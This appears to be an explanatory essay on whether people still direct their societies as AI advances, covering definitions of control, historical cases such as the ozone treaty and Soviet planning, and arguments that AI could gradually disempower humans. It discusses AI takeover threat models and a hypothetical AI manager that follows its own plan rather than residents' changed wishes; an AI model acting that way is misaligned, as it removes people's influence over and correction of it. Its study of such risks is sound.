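# Whether people still direct their societies as AI advances, and how to tell

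## What it means for humanity to direct its own course

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people step by step. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies as institutions come to rely less on human work and judgement, even if AI systems never seize power abruptly, as they do in the more familiar scenario.

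Finding out whether people are losing the ability to direct their societies requires data on wages, laws, votes and much else, as well as some idea of what that ability is. No one voted for the industrial revolution, and no government answers to all eight billion people, so a useful definition has to be loose enough that humanity as a whole could have some self-direction. It also has to be strict enough that humanity could lose it.

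### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who warn of "loss of control" to AI often do not say what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals must not be foregone conclusions. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. By this definition, nobody controls a lottery win, because honest players cannot reliably bring one about, or the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do.

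Control in this sense means getting what one wants, and commanding other things matters only as far as it helps with that. A population could control its food supply without supervising every machine that produces food. It could also lose control without any machine gaining it. One example from Chin and colleagues is courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence.

Some theorists doubt that the word "control" applies to societies at all. Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold that outsiders can at most disturb a political system, not command it. Chin and colleagues, who discuss this view, reply that by control they mean something very close to what these critics recommend instead, such as watching how a system works and shaping its conditions. The reply seems right, but it makes control a matter of degree, so nobody can say whether humanity is in control without specifying which people and which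 goals they mean.

Four things have to hold, on their account, before anyone is in control.

The first part of directing one's own course is the ability to set and change goals. Goals come in layers, from broad ideals down to daily tasks, and most people revise the lower layers constantly. A jobseeker whose application fails sends another, and after enough failures may decide to retire early. Someone who cannot drop a hopeless goal has lost some control, even if nothing else is wrong.

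Directing a course also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures the temperature again to detect any change. Whoever or whatever decides needs a reasonably good model of the surroundings, or the actions won't have the intended effect.

The loop also needs a wide enough variety of responses. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this condition, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. If the owner of a powerful heater has set it never to run at full power, it is in practice a weak heater. Similarly, a legal power that no government would ever use does not effectively add to a society's responses.

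Finally, the goals of the parts have to agree well enough with the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time. Whether they also want to learn the guitar doesn't matter, since that goal neither helps nor harms deliveries. This condition is in tension with the previous one, because drivers with more discretion can handle more kinds of trouble on the road but also have more ways to work against the company.

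Nobody meets all four conditions perfectly, and Chin and colleagues do not ask for that. They are more concerned with whether people can recover from failures, such as a company damaging goods or a government losing an election.

### Requisite variety

The condition about variety has a theorem behind it, which Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, called the law of requisite variety. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things.) A disturbance arrives, a regulator picks a response, and the two together fix the outcome. The regulator might be a thermostat or a ministry. Ashby considers cases in which no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, so that a regulator which always does the same thing lets all the variety through. Here is a made-up case with eight disturbances and two responses, in which letters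 stand for outcomes:

| Disturbance | Outcome under response A | Outcome under response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |
| 5 | e | f |
| 6 | f | e |
| 7 | g | h |
| 8 | h | g |

A good plan is to answer the odd-numbered disturbances with A and the even-numbered ones with B. The results are a, a, c, c, e, e, g, g, which is four different outcomes instead of eight. No plan can do better in any table of this kind. Each outcome appears at most once in a column, so with two columns it can result from at most two disturbances, and eight disturbances must produce at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there are at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the regulator needs at least eight responses.

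Ashby also states the law in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Eight possibilities equal three bits of variety (three yes-or-no distinctions) and two equal one bit, so the outcomes must keep at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four possibilities.

Sometimes the surroundings absorb part of a disturbance, as thick walls keep out some of the cold when a heater is weak. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short restatement of the theorem, calls this "buffering". If each outcome in a column could cover two disturbances instead of one, the floor in the example would fall from four to two.

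Ashby stresses that the law does not depend on experiment, because it concerns the possible arrangements of a table. It limits AI systems as much as parliaments. Its direct use for societies is modest, since nobody can list or count the disturbances a society faces. But it does imply that if the world produces more kinds of trouble and institutions gain no new responses or extra buffering, the best result they can achieve gets worse.

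Ashby wrote that, by the law of requisite variety, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to one man-power and no more, although it is commonly described as total. He added that the future would have to test whether this was true. The rest of the regime's capacity presumably came from officials, soldiers and informers, all of whom had goals of their own. This is the fourth condition again, and it is one reason why replacing such people with machines might matter.

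### Who "humanity" is

Chin and colleagues treat humanity as the largest entity that can be in control. They concede that it is an odd case because it has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another.

Even so, humanity sometimes manages all the steps. Their example is the ozone layer. People detected that CFCs, a family of industrial chemicals, were thinning it, agreed on bans and put them into effect, and the layer has gradually been recovering. They also mention the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals, which are weaker evidence because announcing a goal is only part of control. The ozone case shows that humanity can direct its course in at least some cases, though it does not establish a general capacity to do so.

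The account is too generous in one respect when applied to a whole species. Chin and colleagues let an observer infer goals from behaviour, as someone might watch mathematicians work and infer that their field aims to discover mathematical truths. An observer who does the same with humanity will conclude that it nearly always achieves its goals, because the observer inferred those goals from the results. If a society drifted into spending most of its electricity on computing, the observer could always say that it must have wanted to. Evidence about what people want therefore has to come from a source other than the outcomes.

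It also matters which people direct society. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes a future in which a small group uses AI to govern everyone else from one in which no person governs at all. In his sense, humanity as a species still has influence when civilisation follows the whims of a single human dictator, though he grants that a group which seized power with AI's help would disempower all other humans. To someone outside the ruling group, the two futures might feel much the same.

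The evidence for rule by nobody would differ from the evidence for rule by a few, though. No human decision would change the outcome if nobody ruled, whereas under rule by a few, some people's decisions would change it and most people's would not. To detect rule by a few, it therefore helps to count the members of decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A society could easily show that human decisions still change outcomes even though most people's decisions do not, and an answer that mentions only "humans" would hide this.

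### Ways of losing power

Bales builds his account on two senses of power. Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not. Power to do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions. He derives three forms of disempowerment from these two senses.

Domination is illegitimate power over others. Legitimacy matters because not all power over people disempowers them. A basketball coach decides when players train and where they play, but it would be strange to call the players disempowered if they consent and the coach acts for their good. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People who are well fed and live pleasant lives could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated.

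Bales wrote about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and set slower routes aside. His arguments about what AI systems would do with seized power therefore do not apply to the gradual case, though the definitions mostly do. His point that one party can gain capacity without another losing it also applies, even though domination always has a victim. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gets rich, and the patients can do more too. More capable AI is therefore not in itself evidence of less capable people. He allows an exception for competition over things in limited supply, where one party's acquisition can leave less for the rest.

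Kulveit and colleagues draw a different distinction, between two kinds of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people direct 90 out of 100 units of spending, and some years later 200 out of 1,000. They have more than twice as much to spend, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%. Output would be growing and living standards might never dip, so the usual statistics would look healthy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy, although the economy as a whole looks rich.

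The absolute kind is close to Bales's incapacitation, and few would dispute that it is bad. People disagree about the relative kind. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's life gets worse, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose, but a reader who cares only about living standards has little reason to agree.

### Influence, fit and reversibility

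Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three questions as one. Influence is whether people's wishes or decisions change what happens. Fit is whether people would choose what happens. Reversibility is whether people could still change course if they wanted to.

This three-part arrangement is the reference's own, but each part resembles an idea in the works above. Disenfranchisement is a failure of influence. Fit is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call the alignment of an economy or a state, meaning how far it satisfies what humans want. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term path and any realistic means of restoring that influence. This combines failures of influence and reversibility, and they note that such disempowerment could coexist with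 material prosperity.

The three differ most clearly in the case of a benevolent AI manager. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, objects that they treat handing decisions to AI as bad in itself. It argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI system with the right goals might handle hard problems much better and even increase people's effective control.

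Whether an AI manager would increase people's control depends on what it does when they change their minds. Imagine a town whose AI manager runs the schools, roads and budget exactly as the residents wish. If they come to prefer parks to roads and the manager then builds parks, they have delegated the work but kept their influence, much as the owner of a thermostat does. If the manager is following its own plan, which only happened to match their wishes, it will keep building roads because the residents have no influence over it. A survey taken before they changed their minds would not distinguish the two cases, since the residents would be satisfied in both.

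Chin and colleagues describe arms races as prisoner's dilemmas, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two states each rank the possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst): arming alone is 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual arming 2, and restraint while the other arms 1. If the other side holds back, arming raises a state's result from 3 to 4. If the other side arms, arming raises it from 1 to 2. So both arm, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. Each government could truthfully say that it controls its own policy, yet the result is one that neither would choose over mutual restraint.

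Reversibility can fail while the other two hold. A well-informed population might vote, fairly and by a large majority, for something that nobody can ever undo. They have chosen the outcome they want at the time, but if they or their children later want something different, they will have no way to get it. The town with the AI manager can lose reversibility less noticeably. Its residents may keep a legal right to dismiss the manager for decades, but the right is of little use once nobody in the town knows how to run the waterworks.

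## How much people directed their societies before AI

Any claim that people are losing influence needs a baseline, and some writers think that baseline is zero. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee answers no, because "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have". If he is right, gradual disempowerment would at most replace one set of forces that nobody chose with another.

### The case that nobody was ever steering

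Lee, an engineer who has designed software for 40 years, writes that for most of that time he thought of his programs as purely his own creations, a view he now calls "digital creationism". He thinks the languages, libraries and search engines that engineers use shape a program more than their deliberate decisions do, and that users help determine which programs spread. He borrows a comparison from the French philosopher Alain. Boatbuilders in Brittany copied existing boats, and a very bad boat sank before anyone could copy it, so in a sense the sea designed the boats.

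Lee's main evidence from policy is that privacy laws have produced small print and pop-up windows but little privacy. This is weak evidence for a claim about technology in general, because poor drafting could also explain it. Lee also allows people more influence than his slogan suggests. He thinks that incentives, penalties and public education can nudge the process, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. If so, people have some influence over where the process goes, and they could lose it. His essay is a good argument against total control, which hardly anyone claims to have, but it doesn't rule out partial control.

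In *The Ride of Our Lives*, the physicist Tom Murphy (2022) makes an argument that is harder to answer, comparing humanity to a child on an amusement park ride with an ornamental steering wheel. He reasons that any development that gives a short-term competitive advantage will come to dominate, because groups that refuse it fall behind. Humanity never made a collective decision to farm. Farmers had stored food, growing numbers and full-time soldiers, and foragers on valuable land tended to lose it. *The Ultrasocial Origin of our Existential Crisis* likens farming societies to those of ants and termites, and argues that in all three, producing surplus food subordinated the individual to the needs of the economic order. Farming may have been a collective trap, in which each group farmed because others did, though most would have preferred that nobody did. But we don't know what the first farmers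 preferred.

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes the general form of the problem. One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, and a filter that removes it costs $300 a month. If everyone filters, each farmer makes $700. A farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses $1, so he makes $999 while the others make $699. Every farmer has the same incentive, and once they have all switched off their filters, the waste costs each of them $1,000 a month and they make nothing.

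None of the farmers wanted this outcome, and none miscalculated. The example shows that a thousand farmers deciding separately cannot control the lake, but they could still control it together through an enforced rule requiring filters, which would return everyone to $700. Alexander includes coordination among the things that hold such races back, along with spare resources, physical limits, and the fact that many competitors win only by giving people something they want. The sceptical case therefore depends on how often coordination fails, which is a question about the historical record.

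### How far competition decides

Murphy's argument needs an account of when competition leaves people a choice about a technology, because it is easy to call one compulsory once it has spread. The debate over technological determinism, the view that technology shapes societies more than they shape it, offers such an account. Most people use the term to dismiss someone else's claim, but military–economic adaptationism is a careful version of the view. On this view, people develop and organise technology in many ways, for all kinds of local reasons, but states and firms with less effective arrangements then lose wars or customers, or copy the winners to avoid losing. Which arrangements survive is therefore fairly predictable, even though no one planned the outcome.

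How much people seem to have directed their societies before AI depends above all on the scale considered. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France gets around two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Both are rich countries with access to the same technology, and politics made a large difference between them. But neither has considered giving up electricity, and a country that gave it up would soon be poor and easy to coerce. Choices that stand out in a history of energy policy may therefore hardly be visible in a history of the last thousand years.

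Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested part of this mechanism. They argue that when power is spread more evenly among states, each government has more reason to fear falling behind and so does more to speed up adoption. In their model, a government picks a level of support *s* for a new technology, from 0 (blocking it) to 1. Firms with a stake in the old technology offer political support for keeping *s* low, and consumers offer support for raising it. The government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises

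3*V*(*s*) + *g*_f(*s*) + *g*_c(*s*),

where *V* is the expected payoff from disputes with other states, *g*_f is what the technology does for the firms (it falls as *s* rises) and *g*_c is what it does for consumers (it rises). *V* counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses a dispute. As competition between states intensifies, each increase in *s* adds more to *V*, so the best *s* goes up. It stays below 1 as long as both groups are contributing, which means that domestic resistance never quite disappears.

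They measure how concentrated power is with an index based on each state's share π of the world's military, industrial and demographic resources. With *n* states, the index is the square root of (Σπ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*). Four states with equal shares score 0. If the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the squares add up to 0.30 and the index is √(0.05/0.75), or about 0.26. If one state has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the index is 0.6.

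The data cover twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. A one-standard-deviation fall in the concentration index, from 0.28 to 0.24, is associated with a rise in the adoption rate from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. At the faster rate, use of a technology per person doubles in about twelve and a half years instead of sixteen and a half. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption. This is decent evidence that rivalry between states speeds up the adoption of technology, though a third factor may drive both.

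It is weaker evidence for Murphy's larger claim. The twenty technologies are on the list partly because so many countries adopted them, so the study provides little evidence about whether societies can refuse a technology for good. The same paper also reports plenty of refusal. It cites an estimate by the economists Comin and Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how technologies diffuse, and it notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later, nine have them. Few technologies offer a bigger military advantage, so competition alone is a poor predictor of this outcome.

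### Whether politics can steer the rest of society

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave a different reason for doubt in a 1988 debate with the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, published in 1989. Luhmann held that modern society consists of separate systems, each with its own code. Law distinguishes legal from illegal, the economy distinguishes payment from non-payment, and politics distinguishes holding office from not holding it. In his view, a system registers only what its code can express. He defined steering as reducing a difference between how things are and how they should be, and argued that a system can do this only for differences it observes itself, so politics can steer only politics.

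Suppose a parliament taxes fuel because it wants less traffic. A haulage company faces a higher price and responds as a business would. It might buy electric lorries, charge its customers more, or move its depot across the border. Part of the dispute is about what "steering" means. Luhmann would say, correctly, that the parliament changed the conditions under which the economy steers itself. But if the tax reliably reduces traffic, the parliament also set a goal and achieved it, which is all that Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires.

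The rest of the disagreement is about evidence, and Scharpf's was stronger. He compared how four European countries dealt with the economic crises of the 1970s and attributed their success or failure to their institutions. Austria and Sweden kept unemployment low, whereas West Germany and Britain, which had different central banks and trade unions, did not. Four countries are a small sample, but if politics could not affect the economy at all, differences between political institutions should not have mattered so much.

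Scharpf (1991) accepted that law, science, health care and the media follow their own logic even where they depend heavily on the state, and that attempts under state socialism to subject them directly to politics had blocked their performance. Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) granted that national economic policy might face tighter constraints than it had some decades earlier, but attributed this largely to deliberate political decisions in favour of economic globalisation. On their reading, governments had enough influence to give some of it away. That is hard to reconcile with Luhmann's view, or with the assumption that a society with influence will keep it.

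### Two loops that closed

The ozone case shows how the loop of sensing, deciding and acting can work on a global scale. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would break down ozone in the upper atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had seen large-scale damage. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

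The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which would not have been enough to protect the ozone layer. But the treaty also required regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the limits in response. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. A fund helped poorer countries with the cost, and restrictions on trade with non-members made it expensive to stay out. Like an enforced filter rule for Alexander's lake, these measures made it harder for a country to gain by polluting while others cut back.

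Monitoring and correction under the Montreal Protocol continued after most people had stopped paying attention. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The treaty's scientific panel expects ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

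Smallpox took longer to bring under control. The World Health Organization (WHO) resolved to eradicate it in 1959, but the early effort had little money, and the disease was still infecting more than ten million people a year when the WHO began an intensified programme in 1967. The programme aimed to vaccinate 80% of each population. In eastern Nigeria, a team led by William Foege ran short of vaccine, so they looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. Transmission stopped even though many people in the region were unvaccinated. The programme then made this method central to its work elsewhere. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

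In both cases people reached a goal that they had set in advance and that would not have come about by itself, though they changed the original plan along the way. Both problems were also easier to solve than most. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could hope to sell the replacements. Smallpox has no animal host, its rash is easy to recognise, and one dose of vaccine protects people for years.

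### A loop that half works and one that broke

Societies have detected climate change well, but their action has lagged far behind. Continuous measurements of carbon dioxide in the air began in 1958, and governments set up a scientific panel in 1988 and signed a framework treaty in 1992. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to more than 37 billion in 2024. Emissions are hard to cut because nearly every economic activity produces them, and each country pays for its own cuts while the benefit goes to everyone. The United States has left the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, twice.

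Even so, deliberate policy has had some effect. Subsidies in Germany, and later Chinese industrial policy, helped to make solar panels cheap enough to compete with coal, and projections of warming under existing policies have come down since 2015. People seem to have limited warming by less than most governments say they want, and this shortfall has lasted for more than thirty years.

Soviet central planning failed in another way. The planners had power, since the state owned nearly all industry, and from 1928 it industrialised the country at great speed. Competition with other countries was part of the motive. Stalin warned in 1931, as Milner and Solstad note, that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind and would go under unless it caught up in ten.

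The trouble started with gathering accurate information. Factory managers reported the figures their superiors used to judge them, so they hid spare capacity and hoarded materials. The 1937 census found millions fewer people than the leadership expected, partly because of the famine that followed the seizure of farms and grain. Stalin's government suppressed the results and arrested the officials in charge.

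Central planners also had too few different responses available, or too little "variety" in Ashby's sense. They balanced supply and demand for a few thousand groups of products in an economy with millions of distinct goods. Factories met their targets in whatever way was easiest, which often meant making things nobody could use.

A few Soviet planners had enormous influence over their society, but the results did not fit their plans, which had promised abundance. Most Soviet citizens had no say in the plans and could not safely criticise them, so for them the baseline was close to the one Lee describes.

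### Corrections more than plans

*The Choice Transition*, an essay co-written by Owen Cotton-Barratt, takes a position between Lee's and the opposite extreme. It argues that people are good at steering at small and medium scales, such as constructing a building or running a vaccination campaign, but that at the largest scales they seldom try and often fail when they do. Few institutions, for example, are working out what international politics should look like in fifty years. People in the 1870s were probably not hoping to leave their great-great-grandchildren the modern world of nuclear weapons and social media.

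The essay attributes people's incomplete control over their societies to limited understanding of the long run, lack of concern for it, and difficulty in working together. All three are matters of degree. Where deliberate choice falls short, other forces shape what happens. Some are past choices that are now hard to change, such as constitutions. Others emerge from many small decisions: people buy meat, and the market meets that demand with factory farming, which many of them find repugnant. Nature also limits what societies can do.

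This seems broadly right, though the essay supports it mainly with examples. It ranks the forces by how often each would figure in a good explanation of events, and that will vary with who is explaining and what they want to know. "Scale" is also ambiguous, since it can mean how many people a project involves or how much it tries to change. Smallpox eradication covered the whole planet but had a single goal that anyone could check, while Soviet planning tried to redesign almost everything in one country. If the number of people involved were the main difficulty, eradicating smallpox should have been harder than planning the Soviet economy.

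Holden Karnofsky's essay *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny* (2021) compares the world to a ship and uses "steering" for attempts to anticipate the future and navigate to a better one. He finds the record of such attempts unimpressive, with communism as the obvious warning. But his category includes efforts with very different records. Abolitionists and campaigners for women's rights pressed for specific remedies to specific wrongs and won a great deal. Movements that began with a theory of the whole society, and were certain of it, did far worse. Communists were often right about what was wrong with early industrial capitalism, and pressure from the labour movement helped to improve it, but designing a replacement was harder than identifying the faults.

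People have been able to stop some things, such as the slave trade, and to repair some damage after noticing it. But they have rarely decided in advance what kind of society to have and then got it.

Some large plans have worked. The framers of the United States Constitution designed a whole system of government that has lasted more than two centuries. It has needed 27 amendments and did not prevent a civil war, so the provision for changing it may have mattered as much as the original design. Japan's leaders set out after 1868 to build an industrial state and succeeded, but they had foreign models to copy and feared foreign domination if they failed, which is close to what the determinists would predict. Plans seem to do better when the goal is narrow, when someone else has already reached it, or when the plan includes a way to revise itself.

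A handful of famous cases cannot prove the general claim. People remember the campaigns that won and forget those that died early, so societies seem better at correcting their course than they were. Vetoes also often belong to people who don't act in the majority's interest. When an industry lobbies a government into blocking a better technology, human decisions change the outcome, but not in a way most people would choose. And for much of history the majority had little access to either kind of power, since women, the poor and the inhabitants of colonies could not vote. With those qualifications, the middle position fits the evidence better than Lee's "never" or any claim that humanity used to be in charge.

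### What would count as a loss

If this is the baseline, a claim that people have lost some ability to direct their societies has to show that they can no longer stop or correct the kinds of things they once could. Showing that AI is changing society in ways nobody chose is not enough, because railways and television did that too. The claim should also compare like with like, such as a national parliament's ability to regulate an industry in 2026 and its ability to do so in 1990. Humanity's failure to plan the next century shows little, because humanity has never planned that far ahead.

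A society's ability to correct a harm also depends on how fast the harm develops. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and another nine before rich countries stopped producing CFCs. Eighteen years separated the first WHO resolution on smallpox from the last natural case. Correction worked because the harm built up slowly enough, or stayed the same for long enough, for people to act, check the results and adjust several times. If a new technology did its damage within two or three years, a society could lose much of its ability to correct harm even if its laws, elections and agencies were as good as before.

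A society that governed itself by detailed, reliable plans could lose much of its capacity to do so and still manage. Societies that depend on noticing mistakes late and fixing some of them have a much smaller margin. Having little control therefore makes losing some of it more dangerous, contrary to Lee's conclusion that people who never had control have nothing to lose.

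## Why institutions have served people, and how AI could change that

Societies that notice their mistakes late still need a reason to fix them. Elections and consumer choice provide part of it, but governments and firms have also needed people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has done more than most people realise to keep institutions serving people's interests, and that AI could remove it.

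### The argument in outline

They assume that large institutions broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. They do not claim that institutions are just or that they satisfy everyone.

They then distinguish two kinds of pressure that make institutions serve people. People apply the first deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The second comes from institutions' dependence on human labour and thought. They have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate, even when nobody is deliberately pressuring them. The tendency to serve people for this second reason is called implicit alignment.

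If AI systems take over the labour and thought, both pressures weaken. Suppose a port needs 1,000 dockers, and a strike stops all its traffic. If machines later handle nine containers in ten, a strike by the remaining 100 dockers holds up only a tenth of the traffic, although their legal right to strike hasn't changed.

On this argument, people could lose their influence even if no AI system disobeyed anyone. AI would make institutions that already gain by harming people better at doing so. Failures in the economy, culture and the state would make one another worse, until people could no longer command resources or affect outcomes.

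Kulveit and colleagues say that implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. That also makes it hard to test. Dependence on people is not enough to protect them. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved people for most of their income and treated them appallingly. Dependence seems to protect people only when they can withhold their work without facing consequences they can't bear, so the argument is best read as a claim about bargaining power.

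### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States economy, and most consumers get their money by working. A worker can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all gain from supplying it, and can pay for it because an employer gains from hiring that worker. If employers buy AI labour instead, firms may still make the same goods, but they will make them for whoever then has the income.

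Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ because it could do the new work as well. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they openly or tacitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The economic part of the argument seems to need a similar assumption. If progress stopped while people were still better at a fifth of all valuable work, that fifth could become a bottleneck, and the people who did it might have more leverage than workers have today.

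Firms have several reasons to replace people as soon as they can. AI systems work without rest, and a firm can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages and payroll taxes apply only to human workers. Employers and students may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make worthless, which would leave workers less skilled before the AI systems were ready.

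Wages could be a misleading test of this argument. In an illustration that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be possible whether the argument is right or wrong.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, stories and habits as things that spread by copying, somewhat as genes do. Some spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. But all of them have needed people to carry them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear when they lost out to their neighbours, which limited how harmful a culture could become.

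AI systems that write, recommend and pass on material, partly to one another, could keep ideas spreading without living people to pass them on. A sect that persuaded its members to stop eating would soon die out, but machines could go on spreading its message. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which criticises most of the argument, accepts this point.

The available example, a mild one, is a volatile, defensive character that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes produced in early 2023 and that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, would then behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. This is evidence that a pattern can persist by passing through AI systems, although people did most of the spreading because they found Sydney interesting.

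Human culture could also thrive while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences but remain marginal in the states around them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still choose what to watch and read. Those who fell for harmful material would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing. Kulveit replied in the comments that consumers get their tastes from culture, so whoever produces most of it strongly influences what they demand. He added that people with little money can already influence the very rich through anonymous social media accounts.

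Another commenter drew a more hopeful lesson from the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because few writers on the court's side were as witty. AI could end such shortages of talent, so groups that wanted people to keep power might need only 1% of the resources to make material as engaging as their opponents'. The dispute is over whether human demand can still constrain culture once people no longer produce most of it, and the answer depends partly on how persuasive AI is.

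### The state

The historian Charles Tilly argued that states became more responsive partly because they needed their populations. The need for mass armies and skilled workers gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights.

Kulveit and colleagues name three things that citizens contribute and AI might replace: tax revenue, staff for the army and police, and judgement in making and applying laws. They discuss the second in most detail. A government that mistreats its soldiers' families risks a coup, and individual soldiers may disobey an order they find repugnant. Autonomous weapons have no families, so replacing soldiers with them would weaken these checks. Better surveillance could also let a government break up a protest before it started, which would weaken the threat of revolt.

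Services might improve in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime and petty corruption, where elections continue but politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

It is unclear how much each dependence matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with the conclusion but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not be there to do the work. A state's need for people can also lead it to control them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite on public schooling, argues that governments often built schools after outbreaks of mass violence to teach obedience.

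### How failures could spread

Economies, cultures and states are supposed to check one another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that trouble in one can spread to the others, because the connections between them carry harmful influence as readily as good influence. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to shape laws and attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could similarly spend some of their profits lobbying for rules that make replacement easier.

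Redistribution could replace lost wages, but it would make households depend on the state for their income. Suppose a household earns $60,000 a year and pays $15,000 of it in tax. If the government neglects the household's health or schooling, it risks losing some of that $15,000. Now suppose AI does the household's work, and the government taxes AI profits and sends the household $40,000 a year. The government then loses no revenue if the family falls ill, and it could save up to $40,000 a year by cutting the payment. Because the family relies on that payment, it also has a new reason not to offend the government.

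The family can still vote, and the example of retired people suggests that votes may give people considerable power. Retired people do little paid work and receive large sums from the state, yet governments in rich democracies are usually afraid to cut pensions. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to be old one day and who have leverage besides their votes. No country has tested whether votes would still protect people if almost nobody worked.

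Other remedies have the same problem. If the state regulates culture to protect people from AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what its citizens believe. Giving citizens more direct control of the state exposes it more to whatever has shaped their opinions.

The connections could also help people. Voters with money and reliable information might use the state to protect both. Kulveit and colleagues show that failures can spread, but not that they would spread faster than repairs.

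### Oil states as a test

The closest historical comparison is the rentier state, which is funded by payments for a resource such as oil and depends little on taxing its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) relies heavily on this comparison. It argues that governments should pass a tax on AI use early, before they lose the incentive, and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are fairly well off on average but have little say over their governments. Such countries look more like cases of relative disempowerment than absolute disempowerment.

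In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross published a study of 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He found that oil exports were associated with authoritarian rule, and suggested three reasons. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low and spending high, which weakens demands for a say in government. It also pays for police and soldiers. And growth based on oil may not bring the education and varied jobs that help people organise.

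A correlation like this could arise in other ways. Oil dependence, a common measure, is oil income divided by the size of the whole economy. Suppose two countries each earn $1,000 per person from oil, but one earns $1,000 per person from everything else and the other earns $20,000. Oil makes up 50% of the first economy and about 5% of the second. If bad government made the first country poor, it also made the country more dependent on oil by this measure. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a short survey of the research, cites work by Brunnschweiler and Bulte which found that conflict and weak institutions led to dependence on resources, while abundant resources went with better institutions and faster growth.

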